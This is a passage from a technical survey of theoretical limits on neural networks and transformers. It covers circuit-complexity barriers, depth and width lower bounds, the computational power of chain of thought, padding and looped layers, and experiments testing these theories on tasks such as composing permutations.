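If these functions are secure, no natural proof can show that any problem lies outside TC0. The attack takes time exponential in n, so the functions must resist attackers with that much time, which requires keys much longer than n. The barrier would disappear if someone found fast enough attacks on all such functions in TC0.

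The barrier also does not rule out other kinds of proof. Diagonalization constructs a function that differs from every small circuit in turn, and a property made for one such function need not hold for random ones. Aaronson says this technique lets the proofs of VP ≠ VNP avoid the barrier. Williams had earlier combined diagonalization with fast algorithms to show that some problems in NEXP, the class that nondeterministic programs solve in exponential time, are outside ACC0. ACC0 extends AC0 with gates that count modulo a fixed number, and it is contained in TC0.

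### Depth bounds for networks that answer yes or no

*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel) shows that proving limits on networks directly, without mentioning circuits, does not avoid this difficulty when the inputs are bits and the answer is yes or no. Let f be an explicit function, one given by a definite rule and not merely shown to exist by counting. Suppose that, for some s(n), no ReLU network of depth s(n) with polynomial width and polynomially many bits per weight computes f. Then no polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth proportional to s(n) compute f either. If s(n) grows without limit, f is outside TC0.

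ReLU networks can simulate threshold circuits. If f had threshold circuits of constant depth D, replacing each gate with two ReLU neurons would give a network of depth 2D. By Muroga's bound, its weights would need only polynomially many bits. So proving that f requires ReLU networks of more than constant depth also proves that f is outside TC0.

The theorem also connects comparisons between two fixed network depths to lower bounds for threshold circuits. If an explicit function had polynomial-size ReLU networks of depth 11 but none of depth 10, then no polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth 5 could compute it. Nobody has proved a superpolynomial lower bound for an explicit function even for threshold circuits of depth 3.

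### Functions of real inputs

Telgarsky's sawtooth functions separate deep from shallow networks without any assumption, but they oscillate exponentially fast. Vardi and colleagues ask whether functions that oscillate more slowly could give a similar result. They call a function from [0,1]^d to [0,1] benign if its slope is at most polynomial in d and an algorithm can compute it to within 1/poly(d) in exponential time. A network must approximate the function to within any chosen 1/poly(d), on average over some distribution of inputs.

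For benign functions, the barrier applies again from depth 4. Proving that polynomial-size networks of some constant depth k ≥ 4 cannot approximate a benign function would prove that some problem solvable in exponential time has no polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth k − 2. For k ≥ 6, the proof would also have to be non-natural.

The reason is that a benign function hardly changes when its inputs are rounded. With 100 inputs and a slope of at most 10,000, rounding each input to 23 binary digits changes the output by less than 0.01. The function is then almost determined by 2,300 bits, and a network can approximate it in three stages:

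1. The first layer extracts the digits of each input. A digit near the front switches between 0 and 1 only polynomially often as the input runs from 0 to 1, so polynomially many ReLU neurons can reproduce it except on narrow intervals.
2. The middle layers imitate a threshold circuit that computes the digits of the output.
3. The output neuron adds these digits with the right place values.

If all such networks fail, the intermediate threshold circuit cannot exist. This argument does not apply to Telgarsky's functions because they depend on distant digits, which a shallow network of polynomial size cannot extract.

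An earlier barrier by Vardi and Shamir covered only separations between two constant depths. The newer one covers any depth lower bound, so it also applies to comparisons with networks whose depth grows with d. It does not rule out the known separation between depths 2 and 3, which Daniely proved with a function that is essentially sin(½πd³‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x. This function oscillates at a rate only polynomial in d.

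The requirement that an algorithm can compute the function is essential. Vardi and colleagues use a counting argument to show that there is a function of slope at most 1 that polynomial-size networks with polynomially many bits per weight cannot approximate. The argument doesn't identify the function, and no exponential-time algorithm for it is known. They also find barriers to proving lower bounds on size when depth is unlimited.

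| Function to approximate | What ReLU networks would have to be unable to do | Consequence for circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | succeed with polynomial size and constant depth k ≥ 4 | some exponential-time problem lacks polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth k − 2 |
| Benign and computable in polynomial time | succeed with O(d log² d) neurons | some problem in P lacks threshold circuits with linearly many gates |
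| Exponential slope allowed, computable in exponential time | succeed with polynomial size at any depth | some exponential-time problem is outside P/poly |

The new bound for element distinctness does not settle the second row, because it bounds the number of two-input gates, whereas a single threshold gate can read all the inputs at once.

### An unconditional bound for multi-layer transformers

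Proofs can be unconditional if they use a network's limited width instead of its limited depth. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single transformer layer cannot compose two functions if their domain is too large relative to the layer's parameters. Chen and colleagues extend this result to decoders (transformers with causal masking) with any constant number of layers.

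In their task, the input lists the functions in the reverse of the order in which they are needed. With two functions, it might begin with a table that gives, for every profession and town, the person who does that job there. A second table gives the town where each person lives. Then come a name, Ada, and a profession, dentist. The answer is the dentist in Ada's town. In general, the task is to compute

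i₁ = z₁(i₀), i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), …, i_L = z_L(w_(L−1), i_(L−1))

where the tables z_L, …, z₁ come first, followed by the starting value i₀ and the queries w₁, …, w_(L−1).

Without the queries, the transformer could take a shortcut by looking up the result for Ada's town in the earlier table when it processed the entry for that town, before it reached the question about Ada. Because the profession comes last, the transformer would have to store the answers for every profession at that entry, and they do not fit into a small vector.

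If a decoder has L layers and H heads of dimension d, and stores each number in p bits, it cannot solve the task for inputs of n tokens whenever

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

A transformer with L + 1 layers can solve the task with a constant number of heads, d polylogarithmic in n, and p = log n. One extra layer therefore reduces the required size from a power of n to a power of log n. A one-layer transformer of similar size can also solve the task if it is allowed to write out the L intermediate results.

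The proof assigns the tables and the queries to players in a communication game, with one round per layer. A player can receive messages only from players earlier in the input. For each of its tokens, a player exchanges only about 2Hdp bits with each earlier player, because attention transmits only queries and sums of limited length. Chen and colleagues find, round by round, a large set of possible tables that produce the same messages, while the intermediate result can still take many values. After L rounds, the last player must give the same answers for every table z_L in this set. But fixing the answers for so many intermediate results and queries leaves fewer tables than the set contains, a contradiction.

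The theorem has little bearing on inputs of realistic length. With H = 32 heads of dimension d = 128 and p = 16 bits of precision, H · d · p is 65,536, or 2¹⁶. The bound then applies only when n is at least 2²⁵⁶ for one layer, and at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ for two. The bound also depends on finite precision, because p is part of the product.

For any fixed L, the task is in AC0, because a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can look up one table after another. The decoder fails because its vectors are too small to pass on enough information, so the proof does not have to separate TC0 from any other complexity class.

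The argument depends on masking. In an encoder, the table entries can attend to the queries, so each entry can find the one that follows it in the chain. Each repetition of this step doubles the length of the jumps, so O(log L) layers are enough. Chen and colleagues also show why a comparable bound for encoders would be a breakthrough. Small encoders can simulate constant-depth circuits whose gates depend only on how many of their inputs are 1, because an attention head can average a gate's inputs. Proving that a function is too hard for small encoders would therefore also prove that it is too hard for those circuits.

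Linear wire bounds were already known for such circuits at depth 3 or more, because counting the ones among m bits takes only on the order of m two-input gates. The new bound for element distinctness slightly improves on them. But the simulation only turns circuits into encoders, so a lower bound for circuits does not give one for encoders.

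## What the bounds say about trained language models

A common explanation for the failures of language models is that a single pass through a transformer computes only functions in the circuit class TC0, so the models cannot do reasoning tasks that lie outside it. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to explain why transformers struggle with exact algorithms, but adds that more layers or longer outputs would lift the limit.

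The first premise is a theorem for transformers with log precision. The second depends on unproved separations such as TC0 ≠ NC1, and on placing each task in the right class. Multi-digit addition is in AC0, which is contained in TC0, yet Yuan and colleagues list it among the tasks that fixed-depth transformers cannot do. In binary addition, the carry into a column is 1 exactly when some column to its right contains two 1s and every column in between contains at least one 1. In 0111 + 0001, the rightmost column contains two 1s and the next two columns contain one each, so a carry reaches the fourth column and the sum is 1000. An AC0 circuit can test this condition for all columns at once, so the TC0 bound does not explain why a model fails at long additions.

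Even if both premises hold, the conclusion covers only a model that answers immediately and must be right at every input length.

### Writing out intermediate steps

Language models usually generate text before they answer, and each token of this chain of thought adds depth.

The word problem for five cups, which is complete for NC1, shows the effect. After each permutation, the model can write the arrangement of the cups as a single token, because there are only 120 arrangements. The next token depends only on the last arrangement and the next permutation, so each pass has to fetch two tokens and look up the result in a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. A list of n permutations takes n tokens, and the same few layers work for every n.

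Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove a general version, in which t tokens simulate t steps of a Turing machine. Each token records what the machine writes and how it moves along its tape. To read a cell, the transformer must find the last time the machine visited it. Attention can average the moves so far, but this gives fractions with different denominators. Cell 3 appears as 3/10 at the tenth token and as 3/6 at the sixth. Layer normalisation removes the difference, because the vectors

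(3/10, 1/10, −3/10, −1/10) and (3/6, 1/6, −3/6, −1/6)

both become (3, 1, −3, −1)/√20. Two such vectors have dot product 1 only if they stand for the same cell, so attention can find the matching token.

Conversely, an ordinary program can simulate a transformer that writes t tokens in time about t² + n², ignoring logarithmic factors. With polynomially many tokens, transformers therefore recognise exactly the languages in P. With linearly many tokens, they recognise every regular language (one that a finite-state machine can recognise), but no language that needs more than linear memory. The constructions assume average hard attention and small changes to masking and layer normalisation. The upper bounds hold without these changes.

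Li and colleagues simulate circuits instead of Turing machines. Each token is the value of one gate, and the position vectors list the gates' types and inputs. With polynomially many tokens, the transformer can recognise any language in P/poly, because the position vectors can supply advice. It needs only constant precision. Without the extra tokens, a transformer with that precision would recognise only languages in AC0, so the gain from chain of thought is unconditional in this setting.

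A short chain of thought adds almost no computational power. Suppose a model reads 1,024 tokens and writes ten bits before answering. There are only 1,024 possible ten-bit texts, so a circuit can check them all in parallel. For each text, ten copies of the circuit for a single pass test whether the model would write each bit after the ones before it. Exactly one text passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. The same method works for any number of tokens proportional to log n. Li and colleagues use it to show that transformers with log-precision fixed-point numbers stay in TC0. If TC0 ≠ NC1, the number of tokens needed for the word problem must therefore grow faster than log n.

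### Blank tokens and repeated layers

The extra computation helps only if the model can read back the results. Li and colleagues use this to explain an earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which a model prompted to write only dots before its answer did no better than when it answered directly. Dots give a transformer more positions to compute with in parallel, but they don't add depth.

With polynomially many such blank tokens, fixed-depth transformers recognise exactly the languages in uniform TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove this in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* by having the transformer evaluate the first-order formulas with majority quantifiers that define these languages. For a formula with k variables and an input of length n, the transformer receives n^k blank tokens, one for each way to assign input positions to the variables. A formula with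 two variables therefore needs 100 blank tokens on an input of length 10. Each layer evaluates one part of the formula for all assignments at once.

To go further, the transformer must repeat some of its layers, which is called looping. If it repeats a block about (log n)^d times and also has blank tokens, it recognises exactly the languages in uniform TC^d, the counterpart of TC0 for threshold circuits of depth O((log n)^d). The proof for d ≥ 1 begins with graph connectivity, which takes about log n repetitions because each one can double the length of the paths found so far. Since directed connectivity is complete for NL, the transformer can carry out any translation between problems that takes only logarithmic memory. It can therefore translate its input into a circuit of the right depth and evaluate that circuit level by level. Svete and colleagues show that at constant precision, the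 same number of repetitions gives AC^d, whose circuits have no threshold gates.

| Extra computation | Languages recognised |
|---|---|
| O(log n) written tokens | only languages in TC0 |
| O(n) written tokens | all regular languages and some others |
| polynomially many written tokens | exactly P |
| polynomially many blank tokens | exactly uniform TC0 |
| blank tokens and O((log n)^d) repetitions, d ≥ 1 | exactly uniform TC^d |

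*Looped Transformers* (2026) describes blank tokens and repeated layers as complementary, since blank tokens provide workspace and repetition provides sequential depth. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) notes that repetition can solve strictly more problems than chain of thought when both use logarithmically many iterations. This is because a repeated layer passes on the vectors at all positions, while a written token passes on only a few bits. But even if the number of repetitions can be (log n)^d for any constant d, looped transformers reach only NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. A polynomially long chain of thought can therefore solve more problems, unless NC equals P.

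Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in many blanks at once over several rounds, behave like looped transformers. Svete and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* that, at constant precision, (log n)^d rounds give exactly AC^d. This result requires a model that can choose which blanks to fill and revise earlier choices. If the model fills blanks in random order and still predicts each one perfectly, it can compute nothing outside AC0, because it must be able to give the final answer before any intermediate steps.

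### Inputs of bounded length

A bound for growing n limits how a designer can trade one resource for another as a model's maximum input length rises. It does not show that the model fails on inputs below that maximum, which Kolaitis and Sengupta set at 256,000 tokens in their example.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that depth proportional to log n is enough to recognize every regular language and to decide graph connectivity. The same weights work at every input length, with some layers repeated more times for longer inputs. If the depth stays fixed and TC0 ≠ NC1, the width must grow faster than any polynomial in n to solve the word problem. Adding a constant number of layers each time the input length doubles therefore enlarges the network far less than widening it would.

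For a particular model, the constants matter. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers can decide connectivity in graphs of up to 128 vertices, and 80 layers in graphs of up to 2.1 billion, which is two more layers for each doubling. For regular languages, they give maximum input lengths of 107 and 440,000 at the same depths, or four more layers per doubling. But their theorem for regular languages uses a block of eight layers repeated about log₂ n times for an input of length n, plus nine more layers. By that count, 32 layers are guaranteed to suffice only up to length 4, and 80 layers up to length 256.

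At 2¹⁸ = 262,144 tokens, a construction that uses four layers per doubling would need 77 layers, and one that uses eight would need 153. Whether a model with 80 layers could solve the word problem in one pass over its whole input depends on how many layers the best construction needs, and no theorem shows that 80 are too few.

A model can also fail on some inputs and still be right on most. For a random list of permutations, the answer to the word problem is no with probability 119/120, so a model that always answers no is right on more than 99% of such lists.

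If the task is to name the final arrangement, however, random lists are as hard as any others. Take a list g₁, …, gₙ and random permutations r₁, …, rₙ, and replace the list with

g₁r₁, r₁⁻¹g₂r₂, …, rₙ₋₁⁻¹gₙrₙ

The new list is completely random, and its product is the original product followed by rₙ, which is easy to undo to recover the original. If a threshold circuit were right on 90% of random lists, one could disguise any list in many ways, run the circuit on each version and take the most common answer. With enough versions, some fixed choice of the random permutations would work for every list of length n, and non-uniform TC0 would equal non-uniform NC1. Testing models on the final arrangement for random lists is therefore a fair test of the theory, as long as the lists are long enough.

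### Training networks to track permutations

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to compose random permutations of five objects. The transformers solved the task with chain of thought, but without it their accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5.

Chain of thought also gives a network more training labels, which could explain the improvement. As a control, further networks were trained to output every partial result at the corresponding input position, but could not read these results back. They did not solve the task either, so the extra labels were not enough. Shallow networks trained in this way did well at moderate lengths on addition modulo 7, which is in TC0, so the contrast between the two tasks is consistent with their circuit classes.

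In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) compared architectures on a similar task by measuring how many layers each needed to compose a list of group elements. For a non-solvable group, transformers and state-space models such as Mamba needed more layers as the list grew, while a classical recurrent network needed only one. They also proved that these state-space models, like transformers, lie in TC0, even though they process their input step by step.

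Later recurrent models avoid this limit by changing how the memory is updated. A linear recurrent layer multiplies its memory by a matrix that depends on the current token. To compute parity, the memory must switch back and forth with each 1 in the input. Multiplying by −1 does this, but a matrix with only positive eigenvalues cannot. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi et al., 2024) showed that allowing negative eigenvalues lets such models learn parity. A reflection can also swap two coordinates of the memory, and four swaps are enough for any permutation of five objects, so a layer that applies four reflections per token can solve the word problem. Hybrid models, which combine recurrent layers with attention, can in principle do the same, and they can also look up a distant token, which a small recurrent memory cannot always do.

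The training results in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* give more precise support for the theory. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers of different depths on the word problem for A₅, the non-solvable group of the 60 even permutations of five objects. The required depth grew by about 4.8 layers each time the input length doubled, and a logarithmic curve fitted the data well (r² = 0.93). *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) suggests from this result that training may need logarithmic depth for some automata. The theorems do not predict the figure of 4.8, and a good fit over a limited range cannot establish how depth grows for all input lengths. But the theory correctly predicted which group would be hard and that extra depth would help.

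A network can fit data at its training length without learning a method that works on longer inputs. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves that shallow networks can reproduce step-by-step processes over long sequences, and adds that they may do so "deceptively". Training on short inputs and testing on longer ones is therefore the stricter test.

### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

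Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven theories with what trained models do on 19 tasks, including parity, majority, binary addition, matching brackets, looking up items and finding paths in graphs. Under a theory based on a circuit class, a task counts as easy if it belongs to the class and hard otherwise.

There were three experiments:

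- Transformers with four layers trained and tested on inputs of the same size, from 8 to 256.
- Transformers trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256, with three network sizes and nine ways of encoding positions.
- Five language models, released between 2024 and March 2026, answered without reasoning first, on sizes up to 128.

A task counted as easy if at least one trained network or language model reached 90% at the largest size, with scores on most tasks corrected for guessing. The table shows how often four of the theories were right. Star-free languages are the regular languages that require no counting modulo a fixed number. C-RASP is a simple programming language for transformers. For comparison, the last row shows the score for calling every task hard.

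| Prediction | Same size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16) | Language models (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Every task is hard | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Membership in TC0 predicts task difficulty less accurately than a rule that labels every task hard. Seventeen of the 19 tasks are in TC0 and are therefore predicted to be easy. In the first experiment, all nine wrong predictions were for tasks in TC0 that the networks failed to learn. These errors do not contradict the upper bound, but they show that membership in TC0 is a poor guide to what a transformer will learn.

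The small networks failed at both tasks expected to be hard under the TC0 bound, finding paths in directed graphs and in undirected graphs. But they failed even with eight vertices, and a bound on growth with input size gives no reason to expect failure on graphs that small. They also failed to learn the much easier task of checking whether a given edge appears in a list. Their failure to find paths is therefore weak evidence for the circuit explanation.

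Chain of thought had a large effect. When Altabaa and colleagues let GPT-5 reason before answering, it solved most tasks up to size 128, including parity and finding paths. It still failed at binary addition, which is in AC0. The model ran out of space in 3% to 25% of its addition answers, but it would still have failed with those answers excluded.

### Finer classes and the effects of training

C-RASP made the best predictions for small networks. Its programs combine information from different positions only by counting how many positions so far satisfy a condition. For example, to check whether brackets of one kind are balanced, a program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It accepts if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end. C-RASP is strictly contained in TC0 and cannot compute parity.

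Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, determine exactly which regular languages C-RASP contains. They compare two languages. Strings in the first are built from the blocks ab and bbaa, repeated in any order, and strings in the second are built the same way from ab and aabb. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. Results on the longer strings differed sharply between the two languages, although their structure is very similar and earlier theories give no reason to expect a difference. Across a broader set of regular languages, membership in C-RASP predicted success on longer strings better than any earlier classification.

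Altabaa and colleagues found exceptions in both directions. The task of finding the previous occurrence of the current symbol and reporting the symbol that followed it is outside C-RASP, yet networks in 5 of 27 configurations solved it at eight times the longest training length. C-RASP cannot attend to a position based on that position's content. For a family of lookup tasks with 2^m stored items, a C-RASP program needs a size of at least about 2^m/m, while one softmax attention head needs a width of only about m. C-RASP does contain the languages of brackets nested to a bounded depth, but no network generalised to longer strings of them. The networks that solved the first task encoded relative positions, whereas this version of C-RASP describes transformers without position vectors. A variant of C-RASP might therefore account for some of these results.

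Other failures come from training. With 65,536 eight-bit training examples, the four-layer networks reached only 50% to 59% accuracy on parity, even on the examples they had trained on. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, and parity is in TC0, so a circuit bound does not explain this. Hahn and Rofin instead explain it by parity's sensitivity, since flipping any bit changes the answer. They proved that for functions this sensitive, small changes to the weights of a good solution ruin it. Training is therefore unlikely to find such a solution.

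Better training removed most of the difficulty of finding an edge in a list. Altabaa and colleagues put the question before the list and labelled each edge by whether it was the one being sought. The same four-layer architecture then solved the task at every size except 128, where the best network scored 87%. The architecture could therefore express a solution that training only on final answers had not produced.

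The evidence thus supports explaining models' failures by circuit class when the task is believed to lie outside TC0 and researchers vary the depth or the chain of thought, as in the permutation experiments. Finer classes and theories of training better explain failures on tasks inside TC0.

Learning also limits what chain of thought achieves in practice. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to track permutations step by step, an NC1-complete task. But after training on short lists, the network succeeds only on lists up to a constant factor longer. Many permutations send a given item to the same place, and these similar entries draw attention away from the relevant one. The network generalises much further for groups in which only one element moves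 a given state to another, such as rotations.

For permutations, Huang and colleagues extend the range of list lengths a network can solve by training it on its own solutions. A network that has learned lists of length 2^k can solve lists of length 2^(k+1), and its answers become the training data for the next stage. Ten stages take a network from lists of 8 permutations to lists of 8,192.
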